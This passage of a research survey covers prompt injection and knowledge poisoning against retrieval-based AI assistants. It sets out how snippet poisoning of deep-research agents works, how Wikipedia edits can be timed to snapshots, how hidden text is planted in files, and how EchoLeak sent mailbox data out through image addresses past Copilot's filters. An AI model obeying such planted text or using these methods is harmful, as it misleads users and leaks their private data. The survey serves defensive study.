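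The affected pages made up about 8 in every million, but the chance of retrieving one depends on the question. Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and higher beyond rank 100,000, so a question that well-known sites can answer is less likely to retrieve an affected page than an obscure question is. The instructions also last. Most of the affected pages had archived copies, and 65.8% of the copies from a year earlier already contained a planted instruction.

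In April 2026, Google reported on repeated scans of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions hold two to three billion pages. It searched for typical phrases, had its Gemini model judge their intent and then checked the results by hand. Google found pranks, requests to add useful context to summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, including one site that tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. It also found a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files. Cases it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't give the underlying counts, so the rise could be dozens of cases or thousands, and two measurements three months apart are weak evidence of a trend.

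*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which Sewani wrote for the security company Forcepoint the same month, describes ten live sites. One was designed to make agents send $5,000 through PayPal, and another to obtain a secret key. Sewani argues that similar wording across several domains suggests organised tooling. The evidence is thin, because he searched for four stock phrases and the sites he found were bound to resemble one another. People also copy well-known jokes without coordinating. Khodayari and colleagues found much more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of cases, but saw no sign of coordination.

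The security companies' reports also overlap. The site with the $5,000 payment appears in both Sewani's list and Unit 42's. A fake running-shoe shop that Unit 42 describes is on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the $3 licence scam. Adding up the reports would therefore count some attackers twice. All three companies sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to call the threat serious.

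### Crude attempts and low success rates

These attacks arguably amount to very little so far. Google saw few signs of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered the Google and Forcepoint reports, noted that neither team had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, 99% of the instructions simply told the model to drop its task and do something else, a kind of command that developers have trained models to resist for years.

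Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models and found that resistance was indeed high. Each model saw each instruction in four formats, and the models complied in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or about 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for three small models that received plain text: LFM-2 2.6B, Qwen3.5 0.8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two closed models, which can't be downloaded, were GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, both from 2026. They complied in 5 of 800 trials, or 0.6%.

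These results are good evidence that the planted instructions crawlers can currently find would rarely work on a strong model. They are much weaker evidence about what a capable attacker could do, partly because the surveys searched for stock phrases, which misses paraphrases, most other languages and text inside images. A cloaked page can also show Common Crawl's crawler a clean version, as Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge. The surveys are therefore most likely to miss the more careful attackers.

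The 0.6% is also an average over 100 instructions, most of them written by people who never tested them. A few may work fairly often while the rest never do. An attacker with an account on the target assistant can try dozens and publish the one that works. Ye and colleagues found that injections that exploit a model's confusion about roles can succeed far more often than ordinary ones.

Identifying a planted instruction does not always stop a model from following it. In six of the trials, a model identified the instruction and still followed it, in one case by switching to German.

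The summarising task probably had little effect on whether the models complied, but it limited the harm they could do. A model with no tools can only write a bad summary. The four models that paid for the fake licence had a payment tool and no spending limit, so a single successful attack costs real money. The help assistant shows text, links and images, so the likely harm is somewhere in between. On current evidence, the company could search the web with a strong model and expect planted instructions to affect few customers this year. However, this assumes that attackers won't improve, and Google expects that they will.

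### Slanted pages that contain no instructions

None of these surveys counted pages that mislead a model without giving it instructions. Publishing such pages is knowledge poisoning on the open web, though the mild forms are ordinary marketing. The pages only have to rank well and sound convincing, so whoever writes them doesn't need hidden text or any knowledge of how models process roles.

Website owners have tried to rank higher in search engines since the 1990s. Many now also try to get their pages used in model-written answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) named and tested it in *GEO*. They rewrote web pages in various styles and measured how much of the generated answer drew on each page. Adding statistics, quotations and references to sources increased a page's share of the answer by up to 40%, while repeating keywords,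 an old search-engine tactic, had little effect. They used GPT-3.5 and the search service Perplexity, so the figures are old, but the incentive to optimise has grown since.

An honest author improves a page by adding statistics and references, but a dishonest author can invent them, and the model usually has no way to check. A filter that looks for instructions would pass both pages. Even a human reviewer would have trouble deciding where persuasion becomes an attack, because nearly every commercial page is slanted in its owner's favour.

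Governments can do the same on a larger scale. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that it had asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, and some cited the network's articles as sources.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less disinformation when they tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to dispute the claim. The chatbots mostly referred to the network on questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a data void, a subject with few trustworthy pages, and that there was little evidence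 of successful manipulation.

The two studies' results are more compatible than they look. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network was promoting, which is close to a worst case. A data void is useful to propagandists even if they didn't target it, because a page on a subject that nobody else covers has nothing to outrank. Neither study used 2026 models, so today's rates could be quite different.

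Data voids also exist around small companies. If a customer asks how a small company's software compares with a rival's, the only web page that answers the question may be one the rival wrote. The assistant will find and summarise that page, perhaps with a link. Knowing the official address would have helped a model spot the fake DeBank site, but it doesn't help here, because the page really does belong to the rival and may contain nothing strictly false.

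## What changes when the public can edit the pages?

The rival had to get its comparison page to rank in search results. An attacker who comments on a popular forum thread can skip that work, because the thread already ranks well. Other sites link to it, and readers trust it because of what earlier visitors wrote. To benefit from all of this, the attacker only needs an account, which is usually free.

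In return, the attacker gives up control of the page. A website's owner can leave a false claim up for years, but a false comment on someone else's site stays only until a moderator, an automated filter or another user removes it. The chain of four steps therefore needs an extra factor. Let S be the event that the text is still on the page when the system reads or copies it:

P(success) = P(W) × P(S | W) × P(E | W, S) × P(I | W, S, E) × P(H | W, S, E, I)

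Almost anyone can post, so P(W) is close to one. The best evidence on exposure and influence comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of deep-research agents. The evidence on survival comes mostly from Wikipedia.

User-generated content can also mislead a system when nobody intended it to. Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old joke from Reddit. Moderators had no reason to delete the post, since human readers could tell it was a joke.

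### Many searches, the same few pages

A deep-research agent splits a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. Zhang and colleagues found that on many topics the searches keep returning the same few pages, and that the public can write on some of them. An attacker who can't predict the searches could therefore still add text to a page that the agent may read.

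The researchers started with 16 questions on 11 topics, such as how to cancel Xfinity internet service and which antivirus program is best. A model reworded each question ten times, which made 176 in all, including the originals. The researchers put these to three open-source agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

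Eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, supplied 17% of the URLs that Co-STORM retrieved, 19% of STORM's and 23% of OmniThink's. Reddit alone accounted for more than half of these. The researchers had picked topics where people value other users' advice and where manipulation could be profitable, so the shares would probably be lower for an average question. But the list of eight leaves out many other places where the public can post, such as Xfinity's customer forum, which several of the paper's sample reports cite.

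To find the pages most useful to an attacker, the researchers defined the recurrence of a page u over a set Q of related questions:

ρ(u; Q) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

The sum runs over the questions q in Q, and R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for q. The bracket equals 1 if u is in R(q) and 0 otherwise. A page has a recurrence of 1 if the agent retrieves it for every question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, every agent retrieved at least one page from the eight platforms for two or more questions.

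Some pages were bound to recur because most of the questions were rewordings of each other. But customers also ask the same thing in different words, and an attacker who wants to reach everyone cancelling a subscription needs only one page that comes up for most of them. The same page may also work against several agents. Co-STORM and STORM had 181 recurring pages between them and shared 37.

### Thirteen words on one page

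Posting false text on Reddit would have misled real people, so Zhang and colleagues simulated it. They put a program between each agent and the search service. Whenever the search returned the target page, the program added a short recommendation for an invented product, restaurant or service; otherwise it added nothing.

Reddit blocks simple requests for the full page, so the agents mostly saw search snippets, the extracts of about 25 words shown with each result. The added text was about 13 words at the end of the snippet. For each agent and topic, the target was the publicly writable page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier, unaltered runs.

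| System | Runs exposed to the text | Reports citing the page | Reports mentioning the invented name | Mentions among exposed runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

For STORM, the chain works out as follows:

P(mention) = P(E) × P(mention | E) = 0.762 × 0.486 ≈ 0.37

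The simulation fixed the two earlier factors at one, because the text was always there when the search returned the page. It didn't measure the last factor, harm. A report that recommends an invented restaurant wastes someone's evening at worst. The Xfinity test is more worrying, because it promoted an invented service that helps people cancel. A fraudster could set up a real website under such a name and collect card details. The software company's customers also ask how to cancel their subscriptions, so the same fraud could target them.

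Reports mentioned the name in 22–37% of all runs and in 38–51% of exposed runs (last column). The paper's abstract gives the second range but incorrectly describes it as how often reports cited the attacker's content.

The paper also calls exposure the bottleneck. That fits citations in Co-STORM, which cited the page in every exposed run, but for mentions the drop was larger at the influence step in all three systems. STORM's mention rate would have risen to about 49% if it had retrieved the page every time, and to 76% if every exposed report had mentioned the name. The study has no attack results for 2026 models, which may be less likely than GPT-4o-mini to repeat a product name that only one commenter mentions.

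Even with GPT-4o-mini, some invented topics appeared in reports less often than others. An invented roadside assistance company appeared in two-thirds of Co-STORM's exposed reports and all of STORM's, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 30% of Co-STORM's and none of STORM's. Each of these figures comes from only a handful of runs. Eight words were usually too few to get a mention, and about 20 were enough for Co-STORM and STORM to reach their highest rates in the Xfinity test.

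An attacker can also write on more pages. Altering three pages per topic raised STORM's mention rate to 46%, and altering every page the search returned from one Reddit community raised it to 51%. OmniThink's rate rose to 33% with three pages but fell to 20% with all the community's returned pages, although exposure reached 86%. OmniThink keeps only the three passages most similar to each section of its report, so much of the extra text may not have reached the writing model.

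### Whole threads and a wider range of questions

A 13-word sentence makes up a third of a 38-word snippet, which seems to give too little weight to what honest users wrote in the thread. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with whole Reddit threads from an archive. They targeted three pages per topic, adding about 130 words to the end of threads that were typically 1,000 words long. The planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved.

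Among exposed runs, Co-STORM mentioned the name in 52.5% of reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. The paper compares these rates with those for a single altered snippet and finds Co-STORM's about the same and the others' modestly lower. Three altered snippets are a fairer comparison because the number of pages is then equal, and against those rates every system's mention rate was 9 to 12 percentage points lower. The surrounding discussion offered some protection, but much less than the attacker's tiny share of the text would suggest. The attacker's comment was also at the bottom of the thread, where an agent is more likely to cut it off. Fake accounts could vote it to the top.

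Zhang and colleagues ran another test after a draft of their paper became public. Moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said that people were already planting text there to influence AI answers, and changed their moderation. The researchers took 460 questions from posts in such communities, mostly about compounds that US regulators haven't approved, and tried to make Co-STORM suggest a compound that doesn't exist. The planted text reached Co-STORM for 99 questions (21.5%), and the compound appeared in 46 reports (10%).

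Once the agent had seen the text, it mentioned the name 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main test. But it saw the text only about a third as often. These questions covered many compounds and personal situations instead of rewording a few originals, so one page could reach fewer of them. A single edit therefore helps an attacker most where many people ask nearly the same question, as often happens at a company's help desk.

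The commercial systems are harder to judge because the researchers couldn't alter what those systems retrieve without posting on the live web. Instead, they counted the citations in reports on the original 176 questions. Gemini Deep Research, in a preview version from December 2025, took 12.1% of its 5,157 citations from the eight platforms. OpenAI Deep Research, running on o4-mini, took 0.4% of its 748. OpenAI's system may retrieve few pages from those platforms, or it may read them and cite something else, in which case a planted comment could still influence the report and the user would have no citation to check.

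### Three ways to filter out the planted text

Blocking all eight platforms stops an attack through any of them. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, which then retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and didn't search for replacements. A model graded the reports from 1 to 5, and their average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26.

The paper concludes that blocking makes reports worse, but a drop of 0.04 points is very weak evidence for that. The researchers reply that the grader's scores mostly reflect good writing and barely change when first-hand accounts are lost. This is plausible, especially for a question like how long Xfinity keeps people on hold, but it means we don't know how much blocking harms the reports. A blocklist of famous platforms would also miss the software company's own customer forum, if the company indexed it, just as it misses Xfinity's.

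A fluency filter, which rejects text with high perplexity, did worse. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Such filters made sense against earlier poisoning attacks, which used near-gibberish that software had tuned to match a question. The researchers compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of the same length and found that the planted text had lower perplexity. A model had written it, while the ordinary snippets came from people who use slang and make typos. The filter would therefore be more likely to remove the ordinary snippets than the planted advertisement.

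Reversing the filter to reject unusually fluent comments wouldn't help much, and it would remove many well-written honest ones. Given one planted snippet and one honest one, the best of three fluency measures rated the planted one as more fluent about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In the third test, the researchers looked for signs of the attack in the finished report. They compared each manipulated report with an unaltered report on the same question, and found the two more alike than pairs of unaltered reports on different questions within the topic. STORM's manipulated reports, for example, scored 0.889 for similarity, against 0.796 for the pairs. This suggests that one extra sentence barely changes a report, but the baseline is too generous because two reports on different questions ought to differ more. Comparing two unaltered runs of the same question would have been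 more informative, since a detector would have to distinguish the attack from that normal variation.

The researchers also calculated that having a model judge every snippet from the eight platforms would require 7–11% more model calls. They didn't test whether the model could tell a paid recommendation from a sincere one.

### How long a bad edit stays up

In the simulation, no moderator ever removed the planted text. If only half of such comments stayed up long enough for an agent to read them, STORM's mention rate would fall from 37% to about 19%. Zhang and colleagues say they didn't measure this. They add that search engines take time to notice changes, which can help either the attacker or the moderators. A comment deleted after ten minutes may never enter the search index, but one that does enter it may remain in the snippet after the original is deleted.

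Wikipedia offers better data than Reddit because it keeps a public record of nearly every change. Carlini and colleagues examined 18 months of edits to the English Wikipedia, up to June 2022. Half of the reverts, in which an editor restored the earlier version, came within about five minutes. Roughly 32% took more than an hour and 10% more than a day. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (2026), a study of new editors, found a longer median of 105 minutes for edits that other people reverted within two days. Those included newcomers' edits of every kind, and many were probably honest mistakes that took more thought to reject than obscenities.

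Both studies start from reverts, so they leave out every false edit that nobody caught. To measure those, someone has to plant false claims and keep a list of them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (2008) describes a test that planted small false claims in biographies of philosophers. Editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, with a median response time of two and a quarter hours. At least half were still there after two days, although editors had marked some of these as needing a citation. Magnus repeated his original test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and reported "surprisingly similar results".

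Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes an earlier test in which Alexander Halavais, a professor, inserted several subtle errors, including a false claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours. This result may differ from Magnus's because editors who find one bad edit often check the same user's other changes, and Magnus tried to avoid setting off such a search. An attacker who needs only one sentence on one page leaves little else for editors to find, so Magnus's results are probably the better guide.

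### An edit timed to the copy

Many systems read a saved copy of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Lewis and colleagues, for instance, used a single copy. Wikipedia publishes such copies, called snapshots, so that crawlers won't collect its live pages. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict when the copying program would reach a page and make a false edit just before it did. Without that prediction, an edit that lasts five minutes would have little chance of being copied. Unlike split-view poisoning, which requires lasting control of a web address, this attack requires only a short-lived edit at the right moment.

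At the time of the study, Wikipedia copied its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, and each went through its own block of articles in numerical order. The whole job took nearly a day. Wikipedia published the starting time, and the programs' speed changed little from one snapshot to the next. The attacker could therefore estimate when the program would reach article i:

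tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, and the bracketed term is how long the program took to reach the same article last time. Wikipedia didn't publish that delay, but anyone could infer it from the edits. Suppose a 14:05 edit to one article made it into the last snapshot, and a 14:40 edit to an article further down the block did not. The program must have copied the articles in between at some time from 14:05 to 14:40. By combining many such pairs, the researchers could predict most copying times to within about half an hour, though the true times they checked against were uncertain by roughly another half hour.

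If the attacker makes the edit at time e and an editor reverts it after a delay r, the false text enters the snapshot when

e < tᵢ < e + r

An attacker has to edit a Wikipedia article shortly before it is copied into the snapshot, because an earlier edit gives editors time to remove it and a later one misses the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, their estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is often easier to predict when an article will be copied.

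The researchers made no edits and estimated the 6.5% from records. The estimate uses cautious assumptions about timing and allows one attempt per article, but it doesn't account for the blocks that Wikipedia would impose on anyone who tried this on thousands of pages. An attacker who targets only one article can avoid most of those blocks and try again at the next snapshot. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before publication and may have changed the process since.

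A later revert repairs the live article but has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded. A short calculation shows how much this is worth to the attacker. Let T be the time between snapshots and r now the average time to a revert. An edit at a random moment has a chance of about r/T of entering a snapshot, and then stays in the index for T. The expected time in the index is

(r / T) × T = r

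If attackers can't time their edits, a false edit is shown for the same time on average with snapshots as on the live page, because fewer false edits get into snapshots but those that do last longer. A timed edit that enters a snapshot with probability p has an expected time of p × T, where T is the time between snapshots. With two snapshots a month, T is about 365 hours, so a p of 0.065 gives roughly 24 hours. That is nearly ten times as long as on the live page, where Carlini and colleagues put the average revert time at 2.5 hours. This assumes that the operator loads every new snapshot as soon as it is released. An operator who loads one a year would keep a false edit for much longer, although the attacker would have to guess which snapshot the operator will use.

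Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep the false text up all day. They calculated that this would protect about 90% of articles. Or it could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any reverts trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that editors would catch 90% of malicious edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes.

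An operator doesn't have to wait for Wikipedia to do this. Some wikis let experienced editors mark a revision as checked, and a retrieval system can index only those revisions. The three options compare as follows:

| Source | How a false edit reaches the system | When a revert takes effect | What it handles worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live page | The system fetches the page while the edit is up | At the next fetch, or when the search engine updates its copy | Edits just before a question, and edits nobody notices |
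| Periodic snapshot | The edit is up when the program copies the page | When the operator loads a later snapshot | Edits timed to the copying |
| Reviewed revision | A reviewer accepts the edit | Before indexing, if the reviewer spots the problem | Plausible falsehoods that the reviewer can't check |

Indexing only reviewed revisions is the safest choice against quick vandalism, but it also delays honest corrections. If a supplier recalls a dangerous charger, the live page may carry the warning days before the reviewed one does. The software company could apply the same idea to its customer forum by indexing only threads an employee has approved. That would bring the forum close to a first-party corpus, as long as the employee can judge the answers.

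### Falsehoods that pass review

Moderators are best at catching text that looks wrong. Business Insider's *Wikipedia's longest hoax ever gets busted after more than 10 years* describes a Wikipedia article about an invented criminal. In 2007, someone added that the man had been a star football player at Texas Tech. Within two days, an editor deleted the addition as vandalism of a legitimate article but left the rest of the hoax in place. According to the news site Inverse, another article for more than a decade credited the toaster to Alan MacMasters, a nineteenth-century Scottish student who never existed. That article included a photograph and several citations.

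Errors can last for years on Wikipedia even when no editor intends to deceive. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports that editors took a median of 228 days to correct citations of withdrawn papers in the physical sciences and 2,720 days, or more than seven years, in the life sciences. These citations look normal on the page, and an editor has to check the journal to learn that the paper was withdrawn.

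Zhang and colleagues cite the Zhemao hoaxes as a warning about moderation. From 2012 to 2022, an editor using the name Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles about medieval Russia on the Chinese Wikipedia, inventing wars, princes and a silver mine at Kashin. She claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to support her own edits. Another editor gave her an award. One of her articles, on Soviet deportations of Chinese people, passed the review for Wikipedia's "featured" articles, and volunteers translated it into English, Arabic and Russian.

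She later apologised, saying she was a housewife who couldn't read Russian and had filled the gaps in machine translations with her imagination. Her articles would have suited someone trying to manipulate an AI system, though she wasn't. The Kashin mine was probably a data void in Chinese, so a system asked about it would likely have retrieved her article, which had plenty of detail and a list of references. Indexing only reviewed revisions wouldn't have kept out the featured article.

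The hoax ended when a Chinese novelist, Yifan, read about the mine while researching a book. He noticed that the Russian Wikipedia had much shorter articles on these subjects or none at all, and began checking the citations. Some pointed to editions of books that didn't exist. One citation for a medieval mining technique led to an article about modern automated mining. Software that checks whether a cited work exists could have caught the invented editions, but it would not have flagged the article on automated mining, which was real.

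## What changes when customers upload the documents?

Suppose the software company now lets business customers upload their own files, such as setup notes, contracts and invoices, and ask the assistant about them. The corpus again includes text that the company didn't write, and it now also includes secrets. Zhemao's hoaxes came to light because a stranger could read them and check the citations, but few people will ever read a customer's contract, so a false or hidden line in one may remain until the file is removed.

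On the open web, a planted page that reaches the help assistant can do little more than corrupt an answer. In an uploaded corpus, the planted text is stored with private documents that the model can also read, so the attacker can try to make the model reveal them. Some attackers can extract private information just by asking questions, without planting anything.

### Who wrote the file and who it can harm

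| Situation | Who wrote the file | Whom it can harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user's own file, read only in that user's session | The user | The user, and the operator if the file attacks its software |
| A file the user received | A job applicant, supplier or other outsider | The user, or the organisation the user works for |
| A file in a shared index | Any customer, colleague or correspondent whose text enters the index | Everyone whose questions retrieve the file, and the owners of the documents beside it |

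A user who hides an instruction in their own file gains very little, because they could have typed the same instruction into the chat and nobody else receives the answer.

Received files are different because the uploader didn't write them. A job applicant has no account on the system but gains write access as soon as a recruiter uploads the applicant's CV. The same goes for a supplier's invoice, or a template that the user downloaded and now thinks of as their own. Li (2026) argues in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* that the risk is greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output. For example, a manager might look at an invoice and approve it, and a colleague might then pay whatever amount the assistant reports.

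Emails and support tickets enter a system without anyone choosing to upload them. If an assistant can search an employee's mailbox, anyone who knows the email address can write to the assistant's corpus. If it can search a shared workspace, so can every colleague who can save a document there.

An uploaded file can also reach more people over time. A malicious support ticket can at first mislead only the employee who asks for a summary of it, but it can reach every customer if the software company later adds solved tickets to its help index.

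### Text in the file that isn't on the page

Before a retrieval system can index a file, a parser (also called a loader or an extractor) has to open it and extract the text. A Word document is a compressed archive that stores the body text, footers, comments and formatting in separate files. Word combines these into a page according to its display rules. A parser usually ignores many of those rules, so the text it extracts can differ from what a person sees.

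*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tests how easily an attacker can exploit the difference. Its toolkit, PhantomText, has 19 techniques for manipulating Word, HTML and PDF files. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios across five popular loaders. That figure covers only the loaders, not retrieval or the model's answer. The paper also reports high success rates against six complete systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

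The toolkit's public page, pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, divides the techniques into two families. Injection adds text that people can't see, for example by making it transparent or setting its size to zero. Obfuscation leaves the page looking normal but corrupts the underlying text, for example by replacing letters with look-alikes from another alphabet. A supplier could obfuscate a contract's cancellation clause so that a search for "cancellation" would miss it. The toolkit includes a scanner, but the page lists only the obfuscation techniques as detectable.

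A file can also mislead a model without planted instructions, and sometimes without hidden text. Spreadsheets often display large sums in thousands, so a cell that stores 1,000,000 appears as $1,000. Six of the seven parsers that Li tested extracted the stored number. An attacker could send a budget that shows $1,000 to the manager who approves it, while an assistant reports it as $1,000,000.

Li built five attacks of this kind and tried them on eight products as deployed in October 2026. Four were chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four were coding agents (Codex, Claude Code, Antigravity and GitHub Copilot CLI). Li ran each attack ten times on each product and counted a run as successful if the answer adopted the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy.

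| Attack | Example | Success rate across the eight products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number format | A total displays as $1,000 but the file stores 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Hidden text | An invisible line claims a security certificate | 65% |
| Hidden prefix | An invisible "un" turns "authorized" into "unauthorized" | 61% |
| Omitted text | The parser skips a footer that gives a pressure limit | 58% |
| Slide order | The parser reads text boxes in an order that swaps the parties to a contract | 50% |

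The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials. Li used only a few files and ran each many times, so we can't infer from this rate how often a newly written malicious file would work. But every product failed all ten trials of at least one attack, which shows that current products are vulnerable.

The attacks' success depended heavily on how the product read the file. They misled the Claude chat assistant in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%. They misled Gemini in every trial and Google's Antigravity in 22%. Claude Code and Antigravity often unpacked the file and examined its parts, which sometimes revealed the trick. When Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only a standard parser's output from four of the attacks, all three gave the false reading every time, because the output contained no trace of what the page looked like. A stronger model therefore helps little unless it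 can also look at the original file.

Rejecting every file with hidden content isn't practical either. In a sample of ordinary files, Li found that 7% of Word documents contained hidden text and 71% of presentations contained speaker notes, which don't appear during a slide show. Li's remedy is a program that works out what a person would see and passes only that to the model. It recovered the visible text from all 28 extra test files, but in a separate test, the part that reads the file's code didn't filter out text in a half-point font.

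Checks that run on extracted text, like the model itself, lack information about how the PDF displayed that text. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs, about a third of them with hidden instructions, and tested several detectors. PromptGuard, a classifier for planted instructions, missed many of them when it received only the extracted text. A detector that combined the text with details of how the PDF placed and drew it scored 0.960 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. One simple text-only model scored perfectly, but further checks showed that it relied on quirks of the test files. The combined detector may have similar weaknesses on real documents, since all the test files were synthetic. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents another detector, which found every hidden prompt in 26 artificial files, but that sample is too small to show how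 well it would work on a company's real uploads.

An attacker can also exploit a bug in the parser. Office and PDF files are complicated (the specification for Office files runs to more than 5,000 pages), and the parser has to process a file before anyone knows whether it is safe. A small archive that expands to an enormous size can exhaust a server's memory. A worse bug could let the attacker run code on the server, perhaps with access to other customers' files. Li's study excludes these attacks, which don't involve the language model. They are the main reason to be careful even with files that only the uploader will query. The software company can limit the damage by running the parser in an isolated environment, with strict limits on time and memory and access to nothing but that file.

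### An outsider's email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from the emails and files they can open. In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak private data by sending a single email. The flaw became known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Copilot by someone who couldn't use it. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, which later retrieved the email while answering one of the employee's questions. The instructions told Copilot to take sensitive details from the employee's other material and put them into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software loaded the image, the details went to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

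Microsoft had defences at several points along this route. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but the email read like an ordinary request to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one standard way of writing them. The browser refused to load images from unapproved sites, so the attack sent its request through an approved Microsoft Teams service. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would probably have seen nothing more unusual than a broken image.

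Aim Labs built a working demonstration of the flaw and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

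Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone had "weaponized" prompt injection to steal data from a production system. This is an overstatement, because the only known use was a demonstration and the same product, Copilot, had already had a similar flaw. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes that flaw, which was discovered in February 2024 and which Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click. EchoLeak's main advance was to make the click unnecessary.

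Later in 2025, researchers found a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. In the attack, called ShadowLeak, hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and network might never have seen it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, within about two months after it was reported, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

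All three attacks needed an outsider's text, private data and a way to send data out, so removing any one would have stopped the leak. The way to send data out is often the easiest to remove. *Trust No AI* notes that Amazon fixed a comparable flaw in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. The software company's reason for showing links and images no longer holds once its assistant also reads customers' emails and uploads.

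### A colleague's document

*ConfusedPilot* (2024), which also uses Microsoft's Copilot, examines an attack from inside one organisation. An untrusted employee tries to corrupt Copilot's answer to a colleague's question by saving a document where Copilot can retrieve it. The name comes from the "confused deputy", an old computer security problem in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The colleague might be suspicious of an unfamiliar document from another department but trusts Copilot's answer.

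Copilot can cite the documents it used, so a careful colleague may be able to trace the false claim. But in EchoLeak, the email contained instructions for Copilot to hide its source.

*ConfusedPilot* describes a scenario that researchers tested, not an attack on a real company. The scenario is harder to fix than EchoLeak. Microsoft could close EchoLeak's route through Teams without removing anything customers wanted, but it can't stop employees from adding documents to a workspace meant for sharing them. Better resistance to planted instructions also wouldn't stop a report that contains false sales figures and no instructions.

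### Attacks that only need questions

An attacker may not need write access to the corpus to read it. Reading it hardly mattered when it held public help pages, but is a serious threat when it holds uploaded files, particularly if users are allowed to receive answers based on documents they can't open.

Suppose one of the software company's customers is a travel agency that uploads the discounted rates it has agreed with hotels. The agency's clients can ask the assistant for a quote, which it calculates from those rates, but they mustn't see the rates themselves. Xu and colleagues call such material protected knowledge. The system can't hide the file from clients, because then it couldn't give them a quote.

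The mildest of these attacks is membership inference, in which an attacker who has a document d uses the system's answers to decide whether d is in the corpus D. A hotel that has seen a rival's draft contract might use this to find out whether the agency has it on file. For medical or legal records, a document's presence alone can reveal that someone is a patient or a client.

Early attacks tested rather bluntly whether a document was in the database. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) quotes a passage, which makes the system likely to retrieve it, and asks the model whether the passage appears in its context. *Generating Is Believing* (2024) instead compares the system's answer with the document, since an answer based on the document should resemble it.

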